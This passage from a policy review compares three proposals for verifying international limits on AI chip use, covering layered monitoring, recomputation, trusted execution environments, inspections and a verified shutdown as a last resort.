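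The benefit of using several layers depends on whether they fail independently. If two independent layers each miss 30 per cent of violations, together they miss 9 per cent. But the network taps and analogue sensors may both send their data to trusted clusters for analysis. If the prover compromised a cluster that handled both, both layers could fail at once. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent" and acknowledge that much of the technology has not been built or thoroughly tested. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and whether any of them talk.

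Scher and Thiergart organise their survey around three tasks: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips aren't doing a large training run, and checking that model evaluations are genuine. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how chips could escape control, which could happen if a monitored chip does forbidden work, a new chip never enters the system, or an existing chip stays hidden.

| | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Koopmanschap and Barten |
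|---|---|---|---|
| Role of recomputation | Confirms declared work and supports power-based accounting | Confirms entries in a registry of chip use | One of several checks at monitored sites |
| Role of TEEs | Part of one layer out of six | Mainly confidential model evaluations | Part of the on-chip checks at monitored sites |
| What remains if chip keys leak | Off-chip and personnel layers | Physical inspections and off-chip checks | Inspectors, off-chip checks and, if necessary, shutdown |
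| Main difficulty | Much of the technology is unbuilt or untested | Trusted clusters and reliable classification | Finding small hidden facilities |

All three would use TEEs if they could, and Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. The three differ mainly in what they would rely on if those features failed. Baker and colleagues want other layers to be able to take over. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access, such as inspections, can often replace immature technology.

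Koopmanschap and Barten consider their combination of inspectors, cameras, measurements and reruns sufficient for monitored sites, but they base this on judgement rather than a trial. Their last resort is to switch the chips off and verify that they stay off, using a power meter or an inspector, so that the check does not rely on any key. An honest prover would also lose the use of its chips.
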